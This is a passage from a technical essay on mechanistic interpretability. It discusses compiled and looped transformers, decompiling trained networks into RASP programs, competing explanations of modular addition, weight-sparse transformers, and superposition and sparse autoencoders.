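The match is slightly inexact because softmax always gives the wrong columns a little weight. Giannou and colleagues show that multiplying the scores by log(n³/ε) keeps the error below ε for n columns. For 1,000 columns and an error of 0.001, the multiplier is about 28. The induction head had the same kind of leak in long texts, but here the designer knows the maximum length in advance and can make the leak as small as necessary.

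Small errors might still build up over many passes through the loop. *Loom*, a later looped transformer with a larger instruction set, corrects values that have drifted from +1 and −1, because its calculations would otherwise become unstable. Chip designers use voltage margins for the same purpose.

Other researchers have built the same one-instruction machine in different ways. *ALTA* (2024) describes a programming language similar to RASP but with loops, and a compiler for it. Its version of the machine needs only three layers per instruction and lets a program modify its own instructions, which the nine-layer version does not. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) gives a construction with 23 layers and no attention. *A Simple Multi-Processor Computer Based on Subleq* (2011) describes real hardware, with many of these processors on one cheap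 programmable chip. A SUBLEQ programmer can ignore these differences, at least if the program doesn't modify its own instructions. But if networks without attention can also run the machine, the construction shows little that is specific to transformers.

### Percepta's WebAssembly interpreter

In March 2026 the applied-AI company Percepta announced a transformer that runs programs written in C. According to Percepta's *Field Notes*, it can run them for millions of steps. The transformer's weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set into which C programs can be compiled, and the prompt contains the program as tokens (Tzamos, 2026, *Can LLMs Be Computers?*).

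Unlike the looped machine, this transformer generates one token after another, as a language model does, and cannot change what it has already written. It therefore keeps a growing record of the computation and looks up earlier entries as needed. To add 3 and 5, it puts 3 on a stack (a list that grows and shrinks at one end), puts 5 on top, replaces the two numbers with 8 and outputs 8. With each entry it records the change in the stack's height, here +1, +1 and −1. A head that attends equally to all three entries averages these changes to get 1/3, and multiplying by the number of entries gives the current height, 1.

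Looking up a stored value takes a different kind of head. Every head in this transformer has queries and keys with only two entries, which can be drawn as arrows and points on a flat sheet. The key for index j combines 2j with a penalty of j², so it can be written as (2j, −j²). The query for index i is (i, 1). The score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

which is highest when j equals i. The design uses hard-max attention, which ignores every key except the one with the highest score. Softmax would not do without further adjustment, since the correct index beats its neighbours by only 1, and each neighbour would get more than a third as much attention as the correct index.

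Two-dimensional keys also make lookup faster. An ordinary transformer compares each new query with every earlier key, so each step takes longer as the record grows. In two dimensions, the best match is the key furthest in the query's direction, which is always on the outline of the whole set of keys (the convex hull). A program that keeps this outline in order can find that key by binary search. For a million keys, that takes about 20 comparisons instead of a million.

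The formula also has a possible leak, because the scores grow with the square of the index while the winning margin stays at 1. 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot represent every integer above 2²⁴, which is 4,096², so beyond an index of about 4,000, rounding could make the right entry tie with its neighbour. With 64-bit numbers, the problem would begin only at an index in the tens of millions. An engineer can easily avoid this failure, but could not predict it from the rules of WebAssembly.

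The transformer has seven layers, with 18 heads in each and a residual stream of 36 dimensions. Percepta claims that it generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, uses at most five tokens per instruction, and solves a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. If these figures are right, the transformer executes at least 6,000 instructions per second, while the processor it runs on executes billions. Tzamos also claims that the execution is correct for every program, so a correct Sudoku solver always gives correct solutions. One would expect this of an instruction set, but benchmark scores cannot establish it.

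Tzamos's post leaves it unclear whether the weights were trained or constructed. Tzamos writes that the model "learns" an interpreter, but also mentions machinery for generating the weights. *Loom* lists the weights as "Constructed or trained, unspecified". An interpreter that emerged from training would be evidence that training can find a clean level of abstraction. However, Percepta has since released code that it describes as a way to compile programs directly into transformer weights, which suggests that the weights were constructed.

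Outsiders have started to examine the claims. In *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, a blogger at austegard.com set out to validate them. The *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, another programmer's version of the released code, includes a test that compares it with the original on four small examples. Such a test can show that someone else can reproduce the code's behaviour, but it cannot confirm the advertised speeds or the guarantee for all programs.

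### What training finds on the same tasks

These systems show that a transformer can have a clean level of abstraction, and can even run a general-purpose instruction set, apart from numerical errors that a careful designer can control. A blog post from MIT's Poggio Lab goes much further and treats every transformer as a stored-program computer, with keys and values as the program, the MLP block as the processor, and gradient descent (the usual training method) as the programmer. But those labels fit a transformer with random weights just as well, so they are no evidence that training has written a readable program. Giannou and colleagues speculate that large language models might contain similar subroutines, but warn that their design "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained".

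For each of eight tasks, Weiss and colleagues trained four transformers with as many layers and heads as the task's RASP program needs. The best of the four exceeded 99.5% accuracy on seven tasks and reached 96% on the eighth. But the attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one task, counting how often each token occurs in an input that begins with a special marker.

On reversal, the trained transformer partly matched the program. Its second head did what the program's flip step does, but its first head favoured the last position instead of attending to all positions equally, so the transformer apparently computed the length another way. On sorting, transformers with one layer fewer than the program needs did about as well as larger ones. They seem to have relied on the small alphabet, counting how often each token occurs and working out the order from the counts.

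On three of the harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues also tried rewarding transformers for matching the program's attention patterns. These transformers learned similar patterns and scored above 99%. Training can therefore reach these solutions, but it usually finds others when only correct answers are rewarded. However, the comparison was mostly visual, and transformers with different attention patterns could still be using the same algorithm.

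Lindner and colleagues started with a compiled transformer and compressed its residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained a single matrix, which every block used to read from and write to the stream, and kept all the other weights fixed. They trained the matrix to produce correct answers and to keep every layer similar to the original transformer's. The program that computes the share of x's worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. Training discarded the dimensions for irrelevant letters and let some of the remaining variables overlap, as in superposition.

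A sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layers' outputs differed from the original's, with an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each token's target position. The compiled transformer had a separate dimension for each possible position, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number.

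The compiler's alignment map therefore no longer fitted, even though most of the weights were fixed and training rewarded staying close to the original. The algorithm may have survived, since the compressed transformer still appeared to compute a target position and move each token there. Swapping the position between two inputs under a new map could settle whether it did, but a similarity score cannot. Recovering a RASP program from a transformer trained from scratch is harder still, because there is no original to compare it with.

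### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

Even a perfectly clean level of abstraction may be hard to find by studying the levels below it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to the instruction set, so Jonas and Kording knew that a good analysis should show the chip fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it, sending numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit and storing the result.

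Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulator gave Jonas and Kording the voltage on every wire at every moment, far more than any neuroscientist can record from a brain. They used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as "behaviours".

In their lesion analysis, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. Some were necessary for only one game, but Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistors belong to parts such as adders, which aren't specific to any game,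 and the result would probably not carry over to other games.

For the tuning analysis, the researchers counted each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and plotted how often a transistor switched against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Some transistors appeared to be tuned to brightness, much as neurons in the visual system are. But a transistor affects the screen only through long chains of other operations, so the curve reveals little about its function. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although physically the chip has only one. The groups reflected real differences in how the transistors were connected, but they did not explain how the processor works either.

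These methods found real regularities but did not reveal the registers, the adders or the cycle of fetching and executing instructions. Part of the problem was that the behaviour studied was a game, which uses almost everything the chip can do. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Interpretability researchers usually do study narrow tasks, such as choosing between two names. They can also swap values between runs, which tests a proposed variable more directly than destroying a part does, though someone still has to propose the right variable.

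### Levels that engineers kept apart

The chip may be a poor guide to transformers, however, because engineers deliberately kept its levels separate and nobody does this for a trained network. The study is therefore a somewhat weaker warning about methods. Lesions revealed so little about the games partly because the chip's levels are so well separated. One adder serves every program that adds, so a transistor inside it cannot be specific to a game. Training need not keep a transformer's components this general. A head might contribute mainly to one behaviour, and removing it would then be informative.

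The objection is a reason to doubt that trained transformers have a clean level, since low-level experiments are more likely to explain their behaviour because their levels may not be separate. The chip's designers used voltage margins and standard parts to give it an instruction set. Compiled transformers have a clean level because their designers reserved dimensions for each variable, sharpened the attention and corrected drifting values. These examples give little reason to expect a clean level in a system built without such precautions.

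The objection does not prove that trained transformers lack a clean level. The reversal transformer was trained only to give correct answers, yet its second head matched the RASP program. A failed search for a clean level is also weak evidence that none exists. Jonas and Kording had complete data on a system with a clean level, and their methods still missed it. A failure is stronger evidence if the same method has already succeeded on a system whose workings are known. Tracr allows such tests on transformers, and the circuit-search methods that Miller and colleagues tested succeeded once the ablation methods matched. Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled transformers as a minimum requirement for a method, because real models are far less orderly.

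## Small trained transformers whose algorithms can be checked

A small transformer trained on a single task falls between a compiled transformer and a language model. Its weights come from training, but people know which algorithms would solve the task, so they can recognise one if they find it. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs directly from the weights of such transformers, the reverse of what the Tracr compiler does.

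### Rewriting a transformer as a program

The target language, D-RASP, is a version of RASP that averages with softmax, as real attention heads do. A program starts from two variables, the token at each position and the position itself, and builds all other variables from them.

The rewriting works because the residual stream is a sum. Before the first layer, the vector at position i is eᵢ + pᵢ, where eᵢ represents the token and pᵢ the position. Apart from a constant, a head's score for reading from position j is therefore

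Q(eᵢ + pᵢ) · K(eⱼ + pⱼ)

The head's attention score multiplies out into four products: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each product becomes one line of the program, with its own table of scores. The token-with-token table has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a reader can look up how strongly the head attends from an "x" to an earlier "y". The program no longer includes the individual entries of the residual stream, which usually mean little on their own. The information the head copies also splits into a token part and a position part. These become two new variables, and the same steps apply to the next layer.

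Most transformers apply layer normalisation, a form of rescaling, before each part reads the stream. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Because the standard deviation depends on the whole vector, the contributions no longer separate. Huang and colleagues replace it with a constant. They prove that the program then has exactly the same outputs as the transformer, provided this replacement itself changes nothing. With real networks, they fit the constants and check how much the predictions change.

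The resulting program is far too long to read because it has a separate variable for every path information can take through the network. In a network with four layers and four heads per layer, each first-layer head adds a new version of both initial variables, bringing the total to ten. The rewriting also splits the MLP block into one part per variable, which doubles the total to 20. Each further layer multiplies the total by ten, so the fourth layer's heads take 2,000 variables as input. Each head needs a line for every pairing of a query variable with a key variable, so the four heads in that layer account for 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

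### Pruning the program

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues train a gate for each connection. A closed gate replaces what would pass through with the same constant for every input. Training rewards outputs close to the original transformer's and penalizes each open gate. The researchers first remove connections between whole components, then single paths, then single query-key products, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines. Where possible, they then replace the remaining tables and functions with ready-made ones from a library, such as "the key is one position before the query".

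They count a program as a success if it agrees with the transformer on at least 90% of inputs. To agree on an input, the program must make the same prediction as the transformer at every position that counted in training. They chose this threshold by common sense and report the shortest program that reaches it. On average, the successful programs agree with their transformers on about 95% of inputs.

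The 16-million-line program, from a network that finds the most frequent character in a string, shrank to three lines. The first line computes each character's share of the string, the second uses those shares as scores, and the third applies softmax. The full program from a one-layer network for the same task has 56 lines, and it shrank to an equivalent three-line program.

### A program for nested brackets

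Another network learned to handle strings of brackets nested at most four deep. After each symbol, it has to output every symbol that could come next, including the end of the string. Its extracted program is:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The empty selection in the first line makes the head attend equally to every position so far, so a1 holds the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that begins every string. The second line applies an MLP block to these shares. The third line uses the results directly as scores, and the fourth line converts each score into a separate probability, since several symbols may be possible.

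Nesting depth is a count, but the program has only shares. The start marker solves this problem. It occurs exactly once, so its share is one divided by the number of symbols, and it can serve as a unit. Subtracting the closing share from the opening share and dividing by the marker's share gives the depth:

| Text after the start marker | Shares: marker, opening, closing | Depth | What may come next |
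|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | opening bracket or end |
| ( ( | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 2 | either bracket |
| ( | 1/4, 2/4, 1/4 | 1 | either bracket |
| ( ) | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 0 | opening bracket or end |
| ( ( ( ( | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | 4 | closing bracket only |

The rules in the last column are a human interpretation of the second line. No function in the library matched this MLP block well enough, so Huang and colleagues worked out what it does from its outputs on 11 sample inputs. Such interpretations are common in their results. Across all the published programs, library functions replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations.

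The program also shows why the algorithm might fail on long strings. The MLP block has to detect a difference in the shares that shrinks as the string gets longer. In a string of 150 brackets, one level of depth changes the shares by less than 0.7 percentage points. The network handled every test string of up to 100 symbols correctly but only 98.3% of those with 101 to 150. The shrinking difference may explain this small loss, since counting brackets exactly would not get harder with length.

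Other programs matched algorithms that researchers had already proposed. The method produced the induction head's algorithm for copying a string without repeated tokens, although nobody had supplied it as a candidate.

### Which transformers yield a program

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to find short programs only in networks that still worked on longer inputs, because earlier theory had linked this ability to the existence of a short RASP program. For each task, they tried many architectures and training settings and kept the network that performed best on longer inputs.

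| Result for the best network | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
|---|---|---|
| Works on longer inputs, program found | 8 | 9 |
| Works on longer inputs, no program found | 0 | 5 |
| Fails on longer inputs, no program found | 3 | 3 |

The algorithmic successes include sorting, counting up from one number to another, and several kinds of copying. The three failures are copying strings with many repetitions, adding binary numbers, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even. The formal languages are sets of strings defined by simple rules, such as the bracket strings.

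Networks trained on the same task could also differ in whether they yielded a program. One task was to copy strings that have no repeated tokens. A two-layer network with one head per layer copied 99.1% of the longest strings correctly and yielded a program, but a four-layer network with four heads per layer copied none of them correctly and yielded no program. After 1,400 training steps, the smaller network copied 99.9% of short strings correctly, but no program could reproduce it until later in training.

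The comparison may be unfair to networks that fail on long inputs, because any program extracted from them had to reproduce their outputs on those inputs, including wrong answers that may follow no pattern. Huang and colleagues therefore took six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones, and tried to extract programs that matched them on short inputs alone. This worked for three, but for the other three, replacing layer normalisation still destroyed almost all agreement. A transformer can therefore be nearly always right within its training range even when this method cannot extract a program from it.

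The five formal languages in the table's middle row show that failure to find a program is weak evidence that none exists. The method found programs for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep but not three, although the network for depth three made no errors at any length. That network relied on the division in layer normalisation, which D-RASP can't express.

The researchers trained ten networks per task from different random starting weights. On the most-frequent-character task, the networks yielded seven different pruned circuits but only one program. This resembles the way an instruction set lets the same software run on different hardware. Other tasks gave less consistent results. All ten networks trained to copy strings with unique adjacent pairs worked on long inputs, but only seven yielded programs, and four different programs appeared among those seven.

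These results are the best evidence so far that trained transformers can have a clean algorithm level, but they come from narrow conditions. Each network has at most four layers, learns one formal task, and uses absolute positions (a separate learned vector for each place in the input), which many newer language models don't use. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a short RASP program, because its training data is too varied, though it might contain such programs for particular tasks.

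### One task, several algorithms

Modular addition is a harder case, because several careful studies of it arrived at different algorithms. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by n. With n = 12, this is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount how the explanations multiplied. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed one-layer transformers and found that they place each number on a circle, at an angle of 2πfa/n for a. The frequency f determines how many times the numbers from 0 to n − 1 go around the circle. The transformer adds the two angles and so represents

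[cos(2πf(a + b)/n), sin(2πf(a + b)/n)]

It does this at between three and eight frequencies. Researchers call this the Fourier multiplication algorithm or the Clock.

Later the same year, Zhong and colleagues found that other training settings lead to a different mechanism, the Pizza. The transformer averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the average of the points for 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the average for 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8. Both sums are 4 on a clock, so later parts of the network have to treat opposite directions alike. Averaging fails for opposite numbers. The points for 1 and 7 average to the centre of the circle, as do those for 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network needs other frequencies to distinguish such pairs. Zhong and colleagues also found that a single network can contain both mechanisms.

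All of these networks can choose an answer in the same way. McCracken and colleagues model the score of each candidate k as

h(k) = Σ cos(2πf(k − a − b)/n)

with one term for each frequency. The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1. On the clock face with f = 1 alone, the nearest wrong answers score 0.87, so the right one leads by only 0.13. Adding f = 5 cancels the score of those neighbours. The best wrong answers are then two hours away and score 1, against 2 for the right answer.

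### A more abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number below 91 belongs to both sets.

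A neuron can sort numbers in this way if its response is a wave. With n = 66 and a frequency of 11, the response repeats every six numbers, so the neuron sorts them by their remainder after division by 6. With n = 67, which is prime, the response cannot repeat exactly, but a step of six numbers shifts the wave by only 1/67 of a cycle, so the neuron responds to a fuzzy set of numbers called an approximate coset. If each frequency supplies fuzzy sets that contain the right answer, the network can combine them to find it.

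The theory predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m of them at random, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

A lead of at least a tenth of the maximum score, with 90% probability, requires 6 frequencies when n is 100 and 9 when n is 10,000. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and networks without attention, with one to four layers and many values of n, and the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. A known exception is networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding for their inputs, which use every possible frequency, about n/2.

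Whether the shared algorithm is a clean level depends on what it has to predict. Some parts of the theory are hard to disprove. The definition of an approximate coset allows a set of almost any size, and a neuron that has a wave-shaped response and ignores negative values is bound to be active on such a set. The theory's claims about wave-shaped responses and logarithmic growth could have been wrong, but both held up across many networks.

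The shared algorithm can describe how Clock and Pizza networks normally reach the right answer, but this abstraction leaks when someone edits a single frequency. Suppose a researcher takes the representation at one frequency from the input 1 + 7 on a clock face and substitutes it into the computation for another input. In a Clock network, the substituted representation is a full-strength signal for 8. In a Pizza network, it is the centre of the circle, which contains no information about the sum. The shared algorithm predicts the same result for both networks because it has no variable for the difference between a and b.

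McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of links that programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but breadth-first search also specifies the order in which a program visits the points, and one can check that order in any implementation. The shared algorithm for modular addition specifies less. Stander and colleagues had already challenged an earlier attempt at unification, which treated numbers and permutations as operations that networks compose. They reanalysed networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues treat this result as support for their account, since cosets are a special case of their approximate ones.

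### Recognising the same algorithm in two networks

Part of this dispute is about when two networks count as running the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require stating the algorithm. The paper treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

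To apply this idea, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of another variant of the same network or to those of the other network. They measure similarity by how well a linear map converts one set of activations into the other. The score, called congruity, is 0 if the variant of the same network is always closer and 1 if the other network is closer half the time.

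They calibrated the test on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms as RASP programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

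The test also gave sensible results on indirect object identification, the name-completion task. Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, though two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. If a score like this can be trusted, researchers could study Pythia's 160-million-parameter model and apply the explanation to the 2.8-billion-parameter version. But the method requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so someone has to find the circuit first.

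Sun and Toneva show that their definition fails unless one fixes a level of abstraction in advance. Whether Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm therefore depends on the level chosen. They differ at a level that includes how a network combines two angles, but they are the same at one that includes only fuzzy sets and their overlap. The sorting programs' intermediate score of 0.43 suggests that such similarity comes in degrees.

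### Simplifications that fail on new inputs

A description that matches a network on every familiar input might still fail on new ones, where people would most like to rely on it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using two-layer transformers that predict closing brackets. The training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The transformers were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

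Their algorithm looked like a familiar one, in which the first layer works out the depth at each position and the second uses the depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open. To study the second layer, Friedman and colleagues simplified its queries and keys, for example by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most. Researchers often do this when they plot activations and look for a pattern. Friedman and colleagues put the simplified vectors back into the transformer and compared its predictions with the original's.

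With only four of the 32 dimensions left, the simplified transformer made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on arrangements it had seen in training. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Even a version with eight dimensions failed at depths of 11 and 12 in cases that the original got right, so judging the transformer by its simplified versions would underestimate what it can do.

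A different simplification erred in the other direction, making the transformer look more accurate than it was. The second layer puts nearly all its attention on one bracket, so Friedman and colleagues replaced its attention with a rule that reads only the highest-scoring position. The rule matched the original on familiar strings and new arrangements, but was slightly more accurate on more deeply nested strings. On those strings, the transformer's attention had begun to spread to other brackets, even when the right one still scored highest. "Attend to the last open bracket" described the transformer well, but left out this spread, which caused some of its errors.

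Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers on Java functions and tested them on three other programming languages. Simplifying attention heads changed more predictions in the unfamiliar languages than in Java. The largest effect came from simplifying a head that behaves like an induction head, which reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on other languages when the task was to repeat an earlier word. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. The gaps were larger where the transformer had to use a particular piece of information exactly, as in copying or matching brackets, than where many nearby clues supported the same prediction.

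These experiments simplified one component at a time in small models, so they don't show how badly a description of a whole circuit would fail. But they weaken any claim based only on agreement over familiar inputs. The evidence for the extracted RASP programs is stronger, because Huang and colleagues required agreement on inputs up to three times as long as those in training. However, they also used these longer inputs to prune the programs. A stricter test would compare the program and transformer on a kind of input used neither to train the transformer nor to extract the program.

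### Training transformers to have readable circuits

Researchers can try to make training produce a clean level of abstraction, instead of searching for one afterwards. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. The researchers also kept only about a quarter of the activations non-zero.

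The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could, replacing each part's activation with its average, while keeping the loss at 0.15. That loss corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the right token. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss.

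The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where the model reads from or writes to the residual stream. In the first MLP block, one neuron is active for either kind of quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it selects the matching mark. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which this circuit uses 9. Some nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, but others also respond to unrelated things.

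Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in ten tokens but only 0.02 in 100, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat. The complete model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. The program extracted from Huang and colleagues' bracket network also uses an average, but it compares the average with the share of the start marker, which shrinks at the same rate.

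"Count the open brackets" is therefore a leaky description of this model, and the model's circuit explains the leak. This is close to what Olah hoped features and circuits would provide, a lower-level description that predicts where the higher-level one fails. The prediction is also stronger evidence for the circuit than a pruning score is, because it was about the whole model on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit.

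*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, reports replicating the main results on these circuits but also finding evidence that the circuits may not reflect the model's "true computations". Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely harms performance on the task, so the nodes do matter. But pruning searches for any small set of parts that can do the task alone, and the full model might combine those parts with others in a different way. On the other hand, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

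For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller, and so easier to read, but makes the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think the models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. According to the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, these drawbacks are worth accepting because zero weights guarantee that features have few connections and don't interfere with one another through many small ones.

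Chip designers also give up some efficiency to keep levels separate, so the lost efficiency alone doesn't count against the approach. But their interface works for every program, whereas Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits for three simple tasks by hand, at about a day of work each. Training can make circuits much easier to read, but nobody has shown that it can make a whole model readable.

Gao and colleagues suggest studying an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They train the pair so that a run can switch from one model to the other partway through and still give nearly the same predictions. If this worked well, people could study the sparse model instead of the dense one. The results are preliminary, and any detail lost in the translation would be a new leak in the abstraction.

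## From weights to features in language models

Huang and colleagues could check their extracted programs against known algorithms. Nobody has a list of the algorithms a language model uses, so researchers usually start from the weights and work upwards. The LessWrong commenter who expected higher abstractions to leak extremely badly made an exception for "directions and simple functions on these directions". The exception is justified only if moving from weights to components, and from components to features, introduces little error.

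### Jobs that no single head does

Leaks arise when people describe a part of the network by its job, for instance by calling a head "the one that looks at the previous token". Such a description is reliable only if the part has one job and no other part shares it. Grouping weights into heads and MLP blocks cannot cause a leak by itself, because it doesn't change the network's arithmetic.

Both conditions often fail. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), recounts how researchers first hoped to explain networks neuron by neuron, then found that single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Attention heads also turned out to have mixed roles. Some representations seem to extend over several heads or layers, so analyzing larger components does not solve the problem.

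Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, traced in detail how attention heads share the job of attending to the previous token. They trained a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads each. One head in an early layer puts most of its attention on the previous token, as the first half of an induction circuit should, but other heads in that layer also attend to it a good deal.

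In each layer, one query matrix and one key matrix cover all six heads. Bushnaq and colleagues split both matrices into simpler pieces and found one query piece and one key piece that are active on nearly every token. The two pieces match strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at long ones, and both have weights in several heads. Deleting the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while deleting most other query pieces changed average attention very little. When the pair's contribution to the attention scores was removed, every head that had favoured recent tokens lost its attention to them. A correct description of only the obvious head would therefore miss the rest of the mechanism.

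### Three features in two dimensions

Neurons can have mixed roles because a network may need to represent more features than it has neurons. Superposition is the proposed explanation of how it does so. Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in a vector with only two entries. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores an input by adding the directions of the features that are present. It reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two, so each feature interferes with the readings of the others.

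| Features present | Stored vector | Dot products with A, B, C | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Superposition depends on features being rare. When one feature is present, the non-linear step removes all the interference. When two are present, both readings are half what they should be, and when three are present, the network's output is the same as for an empty input. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, two or more occur together in only about three inputs in 10,000, so the network can represent a third feature and rarely make these errors.

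Two random directions in the 768-entry residual stream of GPT-2 small typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in size, so thousands of features can share the stream with little interference between any two. But if 200 features of strength 1 are present at once, their random interference with another feature's reading typically adds up to about 0.5. Training can produce better directions than random ones, but it can't make more than 768 directions all perpendicular. If a network uses superposition, the reading of one feature therefore depends slightly on which others are present.

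Sharkey and colleagues consider it unsettled whether superposition literally occurs in language models or is just a useful way to think about them. They also point out that most work on superposition examines how networks store features, and much less examines how networks compute with features that share a space.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

Nobody tells researchers which directions a language model uses, so they train a second, much simpler network to find them. This network, a sparse autoencoder, takes an activation vector x from one place in the model, converts it into a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, and tries to rebuild x from the list:

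f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ ensures that no entry of f is negative. Researchers call these entries latents, and each latent has its own direction in W_dec. If latent 512 has the value 3, the autoencoder adds three times direction 512 to its reconstruction x̂. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 small.

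Training runs the autoencoder on activations from a large body of text and reduces the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and S penalizes lists with too many active latents. Some designs add another term, for instance to revive latents that are never active. If the assumptions behind the method hold, the loss is lowest when each rare feature has its own latent.

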